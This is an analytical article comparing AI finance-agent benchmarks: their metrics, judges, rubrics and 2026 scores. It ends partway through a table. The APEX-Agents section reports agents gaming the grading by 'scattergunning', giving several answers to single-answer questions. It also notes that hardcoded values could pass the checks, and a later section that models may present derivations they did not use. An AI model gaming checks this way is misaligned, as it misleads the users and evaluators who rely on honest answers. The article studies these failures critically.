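Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built *APEX-Agents* by having professionals act out whole projects. Teams took roles such as partner and analyst, with one person as the client. Over five to ten days, they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. Each project's collection of files and messages is called a world. The launch version had ten banking worlds, averaging 172 files each, and 160 banking tasks. The most common tasks were sensitivity analyses (46) and DCFs (42). There were also 12 LBO tasks and seven merger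 models.

The agent receives one message and can then take up to 250 steps. It can read mail and chat, open and edit documents, and run code, but it can't search the web. In one short example, it is asked for the price-earnings ratio of the consumer-health company Kenvue. It has to find the share price implied by a DCF model, find earnings per share in a separate set of accounts, divide the price by the earnings, and report the result to two decimal places.

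Most banking tasks end with a brief reply in a message window, and only 27 of the 160 require the agent to create or edit a file. The rubrics are correspondingly short, averaging 2.93 criteria per banking task, and include only what a complete answer must have.

That is the reason for all-or-nothing scoring. The headline metric, *Pass@1*, is the chance that a single attempt at a randomly chosen task will meet every criterion. Vidgen and colleagues estimated it from eight attempts per task:

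$$\text{Pass@1} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{8}$$

Here *T* is the number of tasks and $c_t$ is the number of passing attempts at task *t*. They also reported Pass@8, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, and Pass^8, the share that it solves in all eight. Across all three jobs, GPT-5.2 had a Pass@1 of 23.0%, a Pass@8 of 40.0% and a Pass^8 of 11.0%, so a user could have relied on it for only about a quarter of the tasks it could sometimes do.

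### One merger task, criterion by criterion

Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* describes a task that requires a file. The agent receives a merger model for two companies, labelled BBDC and TVPG, and has to add two tables showing accretion or dilution, which is how much a company's shareholders gain or lose per share from the deal. The tables vary the premium the bidder pays over the market price and the portion of the price it pays in cash. Before filling them in, the agent must raise the merger's operating-profit savings by 4.8 percentage points and reduce the assumed fall in the bidder's share price by 2.1 points.

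The rubric has one criterion for each of the eight results:

| Terms of the bid | BBDC shareholders | TVPG shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% premium, 10% in cash | One exact value | One exact value |
| 10% premium, 15% in cash | 36.83% | One exact value |
| 20% premium, 10% in cash | One exact value | One exact value |
| 20% premium, 15% in cash | One exact value | One exact value |

The criterion for BBDC shareholders at a 10% premium with 15% in cash accepts only 36.83%. A correct analysis that reports 36.8% fails, whereas the text benchmark would allow a small margin.

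An agent that mistypes one cell meets seven of eight criteria, so it gets a mean score of 87.5% on the task but fails under Pass@1. An agent that applies the change in savings to the wrong line will probably get all eight values wrong and score zero on both metrics. Because errors in a financial model tend to spread like this, and because most banking rubrics are even shorter, the two metrics are closer than they would be with 150 criteria. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the leading banking agent in September 2026, had a mean score of 77.1% and a Pass@1 of 71.3%.

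As Mercor describes them, the eight criteria cover only the values in the tables. An agent could calculate those values in Python and paste them in as fixed numbers, and the file would pass. If a banker then changed the premium to 12%, the other values would not update.

### The judge, and models that hedged

Vidgen and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. For each criterion, it received the request, the final output and a log of the agent's changes, but not the agent's intermediate steps. Experts independently marked 747 criteria from 60 tasks, 20 of them in banking, and the judge agreed with them on 98.5%. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.96. That is well above the figure for BankerToolBench's judge, but most APEX-Agents criteria name a specific fact or value, which makes them easier to mark.

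High agreement did not prevent models from exploiting the criteria. In July 2026, Mercor noticed that some agents were raising their scores by giving several answers to single-answer questions. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. For example, a model could report both the mean and the median of a set of valuation multiples instead of choosing one. The criterion checked only whether the right figure appeared, so the judge passed the answer, as would any expert who applied the criterion literally. Bigeard and colleagues had closed this gap in their filing questions with a criterion that fails contradictory answers.

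In version 1.1, released on 8 September 2026, Mercor tells agents not to hedge and gives zero for a criterion when they do. It also reduced the benchmark to 240 tasks, 80 per job, after three rounds of expert review. The first two rounds checked that every task had a single correct answer. Where the answer had been unclear, Mercor added the missing convention to the emails or documents in the world, so that an agent could find it as a new analyst would learn a firm's conventions. Agents differ greatly in how often they search the messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 15%.

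The new judge, a DeepSeek model, detects hedging far better than an ordinary one but rejects more good answers. On a test set of 354 hand-marked criteria, it wrongly failed 8.0% of those the answer met, up from 5.3%. If this rate applied independently to every criterion, a perfect answer to a task with three criteria would fail 22% of the time. The best agents now score above 95% on the consulting tasks, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers must be much lower. The test set may contain many borderline cases.

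### Agent scores from January to November 2026

When the benchmark launched in January 2026, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for first place in banking with a Pass@1 of 27.3%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21.6%. Task writers had been able to test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make the tasks harder. This may have disadvantaged those three models, although GPT-5 still tied for first.

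Gemini 3.7 Flash's September score of 71.3% comes from a Mercor page that describes 160 banking tasks, the original number, so it may not be based on the 80 tasks in version 1.1. On 19 November 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first in banking at 86.9%, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 81.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.9%.

Mercor does not say whether these November figures are mean scores or Pass@1. It calls the mean score its primary metric, but Bennett and colleagues ranked version 1.1 by Pass@1. The figures are probably Pass@1, because most of them match pass rates over 80 tasks with four attempts each. The three banking scores correspond to 278, 262 and 259 passes out of 320, and five of the six scores listed for law and consulting also correspond to whole numbers of passes. Averages of partial credit would rarely do so. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*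 gives three attempts per task, which does not fit the scores, but Bennett and colleagues reported results over four.

If the November figure is a pass rate, the best banking result more than tripled in ten months. Better models probably account for most of the increase, but the tasks, the judge and the harness also changed. Bennett and colleagues say clearer tasks raised scores overall. With only 80 tasks, the margin of error on a score near 87% could be as much as seven points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

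Agents are still inconsistent. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the highest share of tasks solved on all four attempts, at 56.3% across the three jobs. Claude Fable 5.1 led on Pass@1 with 68.6%. An agent that solves a task once may fail it on another attempt, and a banker who doesn't already know the answer can't tell whether the agent got it right.

Results also depend on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* reports a Pass@1 of 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash across all three jobs, while Mercor's September page lists 11.9% for the same model in banking. Banking may be harder for the model, and the harnesses differ, but penalties for hedging could also explain part of the gap. Bennett and colleagues found that some older models lost over 20% on Pass@1 because of these penalties.

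### Why the two benchmarks' scores differ

The best banking score was 63.0% on the text benchmark in November 2025 and 27.3% on APEX-Agents in January 2026. Part of that gap came from the metrics. Across all jobs on APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a Pass@1 of 24.0% but a mean score of 39.5%. Agents also had to find their information among about 170 files, whereas the text benchmark includes the relevant documents in the prompt.

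The gap has since closed. The November 2026 figures are 83.6% on the text benchmark and 86.9% on APEX-Agents, even though APEX-Agents probably uses the stricter metric. One reason may be that agents can run code. In the Coupang case, a model has to estimate beta from a year of daily share prices, which takes a few lines of Python but is laborious in a single written reply.

Access to the tasks is another possible reason. The text benchmark's 400 cases are private, but Mercor has published every APEX-Agents task with its rubric and *gold output*, Mercor's name for a reference answer. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* forbids using the data for training. Nobody outside the AI companies can check whether they comply or whether the answers have entered training data by accident. There is no evidence that models have been trained on the published data, but claims about progress are safer when they rest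 on the private cases.

### No banker has a score

Mercor states that senior analysts still outperform AI on precise modelling work. It gives no human score to support this, for either benchmark.

The closest thing to a human baseline is a check that Vidgen and colleagues ran on 96 of the original 480 agent tasks. Experts who had not written or reviewed a task did it from scratch. Mercor then fixed the minor problems this exposed in the prompt, rubric or description of 10% of the tasks. Vidgen and colleagues report how long the experts took but not how many passed. Grading the experts' answers with the same judge used for the models would have allowed a comparison between them.

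The gold outputs don't show how well an independent banker would score. They meet all their criteria, but the experts checked them against the rubrics when creating them. An independent banker might score lower after rounding differently, choosing another convention or making a mistake. In FinProBench, professionals' own work fell well short of full marks.

A mean score of 83.6% therefore means that the model's answers contain most of what the rubric writers wanted. That share has grown by about 20 points in a year. The score could be above or below what a typical associate would get under the same conditions. It also doesn't show how failures are distributed. A model that misses one small item in every case can have the same mean score as one that gets every sixth case completely wrong, but a bank would much rather use the first.

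### Small tasks with short checklists

Lau and colleagues, who built BankerToolBench, criticise the banking tasks in APEX-Agents as small. They say the tasks average 1.36 hours, only 17% need a file, and they have fewer than three criteria each. All three figures match those Vidgen and colleagues published. BankerToolBench's tasks take several times as long, and its rubrics are far longer.

The 1.36 hours is an estimate by the experts who wrote the tasks, and the true time may be even shorter. In the check on 96 tasks, experts had estimated an average of 1.70 hours, but the work took 1.37. If the banking estimates were too high by the same proportion, the average banking task takes about 1.1 hours.

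Vidgen and colleagues had already explained the short rubrics. Many banking tasks ask for a single value, such as an updated EBITDA, which an agent can reach only by respecting many constraints and updating many intermediate figures, so a single criterion can test a long chain of work. This is a fair defence of the tasks' difficulty, and the 27.3% score at launch supports it. But the explanation doesn't answer the point about files, because a correct EBITDA in a message comes without a workbook that a senior banker could check.

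Version 1.1 slightly addresses the criticism, though Bennett and colleagues don't mention BankerToolBench. In this version, 20 of the 80 banking tasks require a file (25%, up from 17%). The average number of criteria has barely changed, at 2.95.

### How close the tasks come to a real job

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) compare APEX-Agents with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance multimedia projects. They credit APEX-Agents with the messiest setting of the three. In one banking task, the model must calculate the present value of shareholder payouts if a company converts into a property trust. The folder contains the company's documents and a spreadsheet, but also files from unrelated companies and projects. In GDPval, the model receives only the files it needs.

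Brand and Burnham are less convinced by other aspects. As in GDPval, the agent gets one message and one attempt. It doesn't know the firm's wider policies or strategy. The task writers also made tasks harder by testing them on models, and Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. Bankers get many easy requests, so a benchmark designed to be hard for models could understate how useful the models are, even though it leaves out the hardest parts of the job.

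They also suspected that the original harness limited models' performance. It offered dozens of special-purpose tools, many of them thin wrappers around common Python packages that the models could already use, and the agent had to manage the tool list itself. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top overall score at the time, 30%. Mercor has since changed the harness, which may partly explain the later rise in scores.

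Brand and Burnham predict that once models master such benchmarks, people will delegate separate pieces of work and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. A banking analyst, for example, would spend less time building sensitivity tables and more time checking them. The best agents score around 87% on the banking tasks, so a team that delegates eight such tasks should expect about one to come back wrong, with no indication of which.

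## Company-filing research in Finance Agent and BigFinanceBench

In filing research, the model has to find the documents itself, usually in EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's public database, whereas the agents in Mercor's simulated office search a prepared folder. Finance Agent and BigFinanceBench both test this with expert-written questions. Finance Agent grades the answer, while BigFinanceBench also gives points for the steps that lead to it.

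### From an expert's answer to a list of checks

Bigeard and colleagues, including one from Stanford University, built the first version of Finance Agent in 2025 for Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. Seven people from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms helped them sort analysts' work into nine categories. The three easy categories, which cover looking up facts and simple calculations, contain 282 of the 537 questions. One medium-difficulty question is how far Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, beat or missed its own revenue forecast in each quarter of 2024. The hard categories include financial modelling and comparisons between companies.

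For each question, an expert supplied the answer, the source documents and the steps to the answer. A second expert checked the calculations, and the team corrected or dropped any question that contained an error. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o drafted the criteria from these answers. It was given the expert's steps as context but told to write criteria only for the answer, so the steps did not count towards the mark.

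One question asks how the gross profit per vehicle of Carvana, an online used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert's answer is that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, thanks to more efficient operations and technology and to new products such as loan-origination fees. This became five criteria: the two dollar figures, the growth rate and the two reasons. An answer must meet all five and must also pass the contradiction check. With $c_i$ equal to 1 when the answer meets criterion *i*, and *d* equal to 1 when the judge finds a contradiction, the mark is

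$$\text{Mark} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n \times (1-d)$$

Bigeard and colleagues added the contradiction check because language models are better at spotting a conflict between two texts than at confirming that the texts agree on every point.

The Carvana rubric requires more than the question asks. An answer that gives both dollar figures and says profit per vehicle rose by 152% is correct, but it scores zero because it lacks the annual growth rate. An answer that omits either reason for the rise also scores zero, though the question doesn't ask why profit rose. GPT-4o had instructions to avoid criteria that go beyond the question, but these criteria still passed the manual review. A low score on this version may therefore partly reflect how much the experts chose to include in their answers.

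### The 2025 scores and the missing human one

OpenAI's o3 came first in 2025 with 46.8%, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 45.9%. These are class-balanced scores, which average the nine category scores equally. A plain average over all questions reverses the order, with 52.0% for Claude and 51.4% for o3. The formulas are

$$\text{Class-balanced} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}\frac{r_k}{n_k} \qquad\qquad \text{Plain} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

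where $n_k$ is the number of questions in category *k* and $r_k$ is the number the model got right. Class balancing reduces the weight of the easy categories from 53% to 33%. It also makes one of the 29 "complex retrieval" questions count about 3.5 times as much as one of the 102 simple number look-ups. Either choice is reasonable, and with a standard error of 2.2 points the two models were level in any case.

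The models ran in a harness with four tools: a web search, an EDGAR search, a tool that saves the text of a web page, and one that queries the saved text. Models that searched more tended to do better, but only if they used the tools competently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 12 turns per question. GPT-4o Mini made nearly 25 tool calls and scored 10.8%, often because it repeated a search that had just failed. Llama 4 Maverick made fewer than two calls, sometimes tried to extract figures from documents that didn't exist, and scored 3.1%.

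An answer mark reveals little about such differences, as a question about the aerospace company RTX shows. The models had to find how much of certain contractual obligations, acquired through business combinations, RTX expected to use up in each year from 2025 to 2029. OpenAI's o1 used the right sequence of tools but still got the answer wrong. Llama 4 Maverick ran searches but answered without properly reading the results. All-or-nothing marking gives both models a zero, although a developer would fix the two failures in quite different ways.

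Experts took an average of 16.8 minutes per question, at a cost of $25.66. Both figures cover only answering the questions, not writing or reviewing them. The results table shows a dash for the experts' accuracy, yet Bigeard and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap exists between AI and human experts. The gap may well exist, but they didn't measure it, because they used the experts' own answers as the standard. A fair test would have given the questions to other analysts and marked their answers by the same rules, including the five criteria for Carvana.

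The time and cost figures allow a rough estimate of o3's value to a firm. Suppose an analyst checks every answer, catches every error and redoes the wrong ones at $25.66 each. With 51.4% of answers right and a model cost of $3.79, the expected cost per question before checking is 3.79 + 0.486 × 25.66, or about $16.26. The remaining $9.40 pays for about six minutes of the analyst's time. An analyst could confirm a revenue figure against a filing in that time, but probably couldn't check a valuation.

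### Disqualifying errors in the second version

The second version, described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), has 927 questions, and Vals AI bases its published results on 450 that it keeps private. Vals AI says the questions have the depth expected of a second- or third-year investment-banking analyst. The answer usually depends on several filings, and the critical detail is often in a footnote. Agents now also have a calculator and a tool for share-price history, and they get two hours per question.

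The marking changed as well. Each criterion has a weight for its severity, and some are *dealbreakers*, meaning facts or numbers without which the answer is no use. The main score is

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer fails any dealbreaker} \\[4pt] 100\cdot\dfrac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the mark on criterion *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. This is a validity gate with its ceiling set at zero. Vals AI also reports an all-or-nothing score, called All-Pass.

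One sample question asks whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay policyholders a rebate in fiscal 2020 or 2025 and, if not, in which year it came closer. Insurers must spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, and they owe a rebate when they spend less. The answer that Vals AI published, which met every criterion, divides medical costs by premium revenue:

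$$\frac{86{,}264}{100{,}055} = 86.2\%\ \text{in 2020} \qquad\qquad \frac{157{,}702}{171{,}556} = 91.9\%\ \text{in 2025}$$

Centene was above both minimums in both years and closer to a rebate in 2020. Now suppose that an agent divides by premium *and service* revenue, a larger total that also appears in the accounts. The 2020 ratio drops to 83.1%, below the 85% minimum, and the agent concludes that Centene probably did owe a rebate. If that conclusion is a dealbreaker, the answer scores zero even though the medical costs, the legal minimums and the arithmetic are all correct. An answer that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out a ratio worth two points in ten scores 80. (The weights and the choice of dealbreaker are invented for illustration.)

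Zero is a defensible mark for the first answer, because a senior banker who repeated its conclusion to a client would be wrong. But dealbreakers depend heavily on the question having only one correct answer, as Vals AI requires. The Centene question barely meets that requirement. Insurers owe rebates plan by plan, and the published answer notes that Centene recorded liabilities of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025 for plans below the minimum. An analyst who answered "yes" on those grounds would have a good case but might still get zero.

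The rubrics also include criteria for insights that a skilled analyst would offer unprompted, as the Carvana rubric did. In the second version, an answer that omits one usually loses a few points instead of the whole mark, unless the criterion is a dealbreaker.

A jury of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, does the marking. Using models from three competing companies should reduce the effect of any bias a judge has in favour of its own maker's models. Vals AI does not report how often the jury agrees with human experts.

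### Good at reading, poor at modelling

The final results for the second version date from 29 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.40%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash at 61.44% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 61.34%. The best scores by category differ far more than the leading models do:

| Category | Example of a task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare Rapid7's quarterly results with its earlier guidance | 84.8% |
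| General qualitative | Compare how Walmart, Costco and Target allocate capital | 83.4% |
| General quantitative | Compare how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | Measure how Sun Communities' shares reacted to the sale of its marinas | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | Track changes in Boeing's segment reporting over three years | 74.5% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile Honeywell's operating income with its segment profit | 60.5% |
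| Comparables | Rank large US banks by capital above the regulatory minimum | 52.0% |
| Precedents | Rank recent takeovers of industrial distributors by their multiple of EBITDA | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | Decide whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri on stated assumptions | 34.5% |

Each figure is the best score that any of 81 models achieved in that category, so the scores are on the high side. Categories have an average of 50 private questions, and the margin of error on the modelling score could be as much as 13 points. The 50-point gap between earnings analysis and modelling is still far too large to be chance. Models now do well when the work is mainly finding and comparing what companies have disclosed, but much worse when they have to make several companies' figures comparable or complete a long calculation.

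Long calculations give errors more chances. An agent that gets each of ten dependent steps right 90% of the time will finish correctly in only 35% of attempts ($0.9^{10}$), roughly equal to the best score in the modelling category. Vals AI also made the marking stricter in this version by tightening the numerical tolerances. On one discounted cash flow question, GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. Its answers were close to the required figures but outside the accepted range, and it scored zero on most criteria. An analyst reviewing that work might have found one rounding error, or a wrong input that happened to have little effect.

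Vals AI gives two figures for the best All-Pass result, 55.79% and 50.88%. The lower one is probably an earlier leader's score, because on 30 August AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a buyer's guide to research software, still listed 60.60% as the top partial-credit score.

If the 55.79% rate of perfect answers belongs to Gemini 4 Argon, most of its answers scored either full marks or zero. The imperfect answers contributed only 9.6 points to its main score of 65.40%. If those that passed the dealbreakers earned 80% on average, about 12% of all answers received partial credit and another 32% scored zero. The zeros matter most to a bank, because those answers contain an error that Vals AI's experts consider disqualifying.

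The choice of model has little effect on the cost of using such a system. Gemini 4 Argon costs $4.38 per question and Muse Spark Open costs $0.77. At the 2025 experts' rate of about $1.53 a minute, the $3.61 difference would buy less than two and a half minutes of checking. Gemini 4 Argon's four extra points of accuracy could easily be worth more than that if they keep an undetected error from reaching a client.

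Some of the failures have little to do with financial reasoning. In a separate test on finance-analysis questions, Vals AI replaced the models' built-in web search with Exa, an outside search tool. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that Claude Fable 5 rose from 44.8% to 53.6% and Grok 4.5 from 32.1% to 41.9%. The better search tool alone raised each model's score by about nine to ten points. Readers cannot tell from a final-answer score whether a model failed at search or at financial reasoning.

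### Why the versions don't form a time series

Vals AI no longer runs the second version on new models. It replaced that version with Finance Agent v2.1, which has revised questions and rubrics and a new jury of AI judges. Version 2.1 entered the company's overall ranking on 19 October 2026. According to Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led v2.1 on 25 November with 69.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 68.6%. The finance part of that index averages Finance Agent with a separate Excel modelling benchmark.

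Eight models scored between 67% and 70% on v2.1. One of them, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. If v2.1 still has about 450 private questions, sampling error makes the order of these eight mostly uncertain.

Somebody who put the best score from each version on one chart would see 46.8% in 2025, 64.4% in May 2026, 65.4% in October and 69.5% in November. The chart would show rapid progress followed by a summer of almost none. The scores of models that took more than one version tell a different story:

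| Model | v1.1 | v2 | v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 51.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 | 60.4% | 44.1% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 65.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 52.0% | 61.8% |

The first column comes from Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), which Claude Opus 4.7 led when v2 replaced it. Opus 4.7 scored 13 points lower on v2, which has harder questions and stricter marking. Gemini 4 Argon therefore beat Opus 4.7 by 14 points on v2, while the chart shows a gain of one point over the same period.

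The move from v2 to v2.1 distorts the results in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 gained nine points and Gemini 4 Argon only two, which turned a clear lead for Gemini into a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol went from slightly behind GPT-6 Astra to slightly ahead. Vals AI changed the questions, rubrics and judges at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped which model. A bank that chose its supplier from the October ranking would have a weaker case for that choice under the revised ranking.

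The 2025 figure isn't directly comparable with the rest of the series either, because Bigeard and colleagues tested models on all 537 questions, while the public leaderboard covered only the 337 that the company kept private. Model scores on the private questions and on the rest had a correlation of 0.98, so this difference matters less than the later changes, but one set could still be harder than the other.

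### Points for the steps in BigFinanceBench

Finance Agent's marking ignored the steps its experts wrote down, but BigFinanceBench, which appeared in June 2026, awards points for intermediate steps. Each of its 928 questions has a reference answer and a weighted rubric that divides the derivation into parts a judge can check separately, such as the right source, line item, adjustment and formula. The rubrics total 36,241 points, or about 39 per question.

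The Centene question illustrates the effect, although it comes from Finance Agent. The 40-point rubric below is invented. The first answer does the full calculation. The second divides by premium and service revenue, and so concludes that Centene owed a rebate for 2020. The third quotes the two ratios from Centene's annual reports, which call them the health benefits ratio.

| Step | Points | Full calculation | Wrong revenue figure | Quoted ratios |
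|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the annual reports for both years | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes medical costs from the accounts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes premium revenue without service revenue | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides costs by revenue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| States ratios of 86.2% and 91.9% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Compares them with the legal minimum | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Concludes that no rebate was due and 2020 was closer | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
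| **Total** | **40** | **40** | **18** | **22** |

If only the conclusion and the ratios were marked, the first and third answers would get 100% and the second would get nothing. Step marking gives the first answer 100%, the third 55% and the second 45%. It shows that a single bad choice of denominator made the second answer's ratios and conclusion wrong. But it puts that answer only ten points behind the third, which is correct and comes from an authoritative source. Most analysts would use the third answer's method, because the company has already done the division.

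BigFinanceBench reports final-answer accuracy alongside the rubric score, so readers can see when the two differ. The best of the ten systems tested earned 58.8% of the points. A score of that size can include considerable credit for work that ended in a wrong answer. For example, if a hypothetical system earned 60% of the points and got half of its final answers right, its wrong answers would average 20% even if every right answer earned full points. If the right answers averaged 85% because of gaps in their workings, the wrong ones would average 35%.

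The share of criteria passed can also differ from the share of points earned. If a system passed 60% of the criteria but earned only 50% of the points, the criteria it failed would be worth 1.5 times as much, on average, as the ones it passed. Assuming the experts gave the most points to the most important steps, such a system would be better at the routine parts of a derivation than at the decisive ones.

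Averages like these can't measure how often a right answer rests on a faulty derivation. Measuring that requires counting individual answers, and the result would depend heavily on how "faulty" is defined. Under the invented rubric, the answer with the quoted ratios would look like a correct conclusion with most of its workings missing.

### Judgements that no filing can settle

Senior analysts spend much of their time on questions without a reference answer, such as whether a company's profit margins will last or whether its shares are worth buying. The later share price is a poor guide to the quality of their judgement, because good reasoning can still lose money. One alternative is to record what experienced analysts do with the same material and score a model by how closely its actions match theirs. This is an extreme form of step marking, in which the expert's steps are the only standard.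 It is appealing because investment firms are reluctant to act on reasoning they can't follow, and they can more easily trust reasoning that resembles their own analysts'.

The weakness is that the practising analysts whose workbooks Lu and colleagues collected often valued the same company quite differently, so a model could closely match one analyst and look wrong to another. A model that spotted something all the analysts had missed would lose marks for it. A high score would usefully show that the model works like the experts in the sample, but not that its judgements are good.

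Grading whole reports for quality avoids tying the score to one way of reaching an answer. AllMind's guide describes one such test, Deep FinResearch Bench, in which professional analysts averaged 2.84 on a four-point scale and the AI systems averaged 2.31. Unlike Finance Agent, it includes a score for people. However, a developer can't tell what to fix from a number like 2.31.

### What step marking gains and what it costs

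Step marking is useful to a bank mainly because it tests whether somebody else can check the work. An analyst who reports only that Centene's ratio was 86.2% leaves her manager to repeat the search. If she names the filing and the line items, he can confirm the figure in a minute or two. Visible steps reduce the cost of review, and the estimate for o3 showed that this cost decides whether the model saves money. Developers can also use the steps to see whether a model failed at finding documents, choosing figures or calculating.

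However, the judge can mark only the steps that the model writes down, and a language model may present a derivation that it didn't use to reach its number. With 39 points available per question, spelling out everything also helps the score. The published Centene answer has several sections and a table, for a question that an analyst could answer in three sentences. A manager in a hurry might prefer those three sentences with a link to the filing.

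The most serious drawback is that a rubric can penalise a valid method that its writer did not use. FinQA gives a rough idea of how large this effect is among people. The outside professionals matched the expert's calculations four percentage points less often than they matched the expert's final numbers. Most of those questions needed only one step. A derivation with a dozen steps has many more valid variations, so the penalty on BigFinanceBench could be larger.

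Rubric writers can reduce the penalty by describing what a step must establish instead of how to carry it out. In the Centene example, one criterion could award the 18 points for costs, revenue and division to any answer that either calculates the ratio from premium revenue or cites the company's own figure. The answer that quotes the ratios would then get all 40 points, and the one with the wrong revenue figure would fall from 18 points to 8. Rubric writers would need to identify the alternative methods first, and the most likely way to find them is to have several analysts answer each question independently before anyone writes the rubric.

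## BankerToolBench's full assignments for junior bankers

BankerToolBench brought several bankers together before finalizing any rubrics, and they struggled to agree on what to check. One reason is the size of the assignments, which are full deliverables that take hours, whereas Finance Agent's questions take minutes.

Handshake AI, which published the benchmark in April 2026, is the business arm of the careers platform Handshake, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. The project drew on 502 current and former bankers, of whom 322 answered surveys, eight gave hour-long interviews and 172 wrote, completed and reviewed the tasks. Those 172 worked more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours for each of the 100 tasks, though that includes time spent on drafts left out of the benchmark.

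### What the agent receives

In one assignment, a vice president wants a merger model in which Raytheon buys General Dynamics. The prompt sets a 20% premium over the share price, with 60% of the price paid in new shares. It also specifies three drop-down menus, one of which switches between refinancing the target's debt and taking it on. The agent must produce a working Excel model with a balance sheet, an income statement and a table showing how earnings per share change with the terms of the bid.

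Every task comes with at least one Excel file, and some also include PDFs or slides. The agent can also use three tools, which provide SEC filings, company logos and market data on about 690 US companies. Each task has a past date, and the tools return only information that was available by then. This keeps the test the same for later models, although a newer model's training data may include what happened after that date.

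The deliverable includes an Excel workbook in 86 tasks and a PowerPoint deck in 51. In 36 tasks, the agent must submit Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files with matching figures. The prompts leave the method and many of the assumptions open, as a senior banker would, but they specify formatting and house conventions in more detail than a junior would normally get, because Lau and colleagues found that agents know these poorly.

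### How surveys set the task mix

In the larger survey, 193 bankers rated each kind of work for how often it comes up, how long it takes, how much skill it needs and how much harm an error would do. In the other, 129 bankers said where they would pay for AI help. Lau and colleagues kept the kinds of work that bankers considered valuable and gave each a target share of the benchmark:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{f_k + d_k}{\sum_j (f_j + d_j)}$$

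Here, $f_k$ and $d_k$ are the average ratings for frequency and duration, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest-rated kind of work to 1 for the highest.

The time bankers spend on each kind of work is its frequency multiplied by its duration, but the formula adds the two ratings. A quick daily chore can therefore get the same share as a weekly job that takes far more time each month. The formula also leaves out the harm ratings, so work where mistakes do more harm gets no extra weight.

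The final benchmark has 62 tasks on mergers and acquisitions, 19 on leveraged finance, 10 on share issues and 6 on debt issues, plus 3 that combine mergers and leveraged finance. Almost 17% of the larger survey's respondents worked on debt issues, so debt tasks seem underrepresented. Models also did worst on them. If they made up 17% of the benchmark, GPT-5.4, the best model, would average about two points lower.

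Only 10% of bankers said the AI tools they already used met their needs, and 78% complained of too many errors. A managing director and a director told Lau and colleagues that their firms would pay $50,000 and $96,000 a year for an agent that could do the benchmark's tasks reliably.

### Why committees gave way to templates

At first, committees of bankers were supposed to write the rubrics, drawing on their criticisms of one another's work and of AI attempts. The bankers struggled to reach a consensus, and their rubrics for similar tasks differed haphazardly, so a score of 60 on one buyout model would not have meant the same thing as a 60 on another.

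Lau and colleagues then gave the bankers criteria drafted by a language model to adapt. They also set targets for the number and weight of criteria in each category, based on senior bankers' views of what matters most. Templates for each type of task listed the standard checks, so the writer of a buyout rubric, for example, only had to fill in the correct EBITDA and debt.

With these aids, the work on each task followed the same steps:

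1. An author turned a job they had done at their own bank into a prompt, did the task with the agent's files and tools, and drafted criteria after comparing the result with an AI attempt.
2. A second banker, experienced in writing rubrics, reviewed the prompt, the author's deliverable and the criteria. The two went back and forth until both were satisfied.
3. Two more bankers checked everything, and either could send the task back.

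The aids made the rubrics more consistent, but they did not resolve the bankers' disagreement. The templates and targets now settled much of what the committees had argued about. One author still wrote the reference answer, and comparing it with an AI attempt probably made the rubrics best at catching the mistakes that models made in early 2026.

### What the criteria check

Each criterion belongs to one of six categories. The last column shows how the criteria divide up in a sample of 13 tasks that bankers marked by hand.

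| Category | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Client readiness and presentation | Layout, names, colours, general polish | 34% |
| Technical correctness | Method, working formulas, key figures | 26% |
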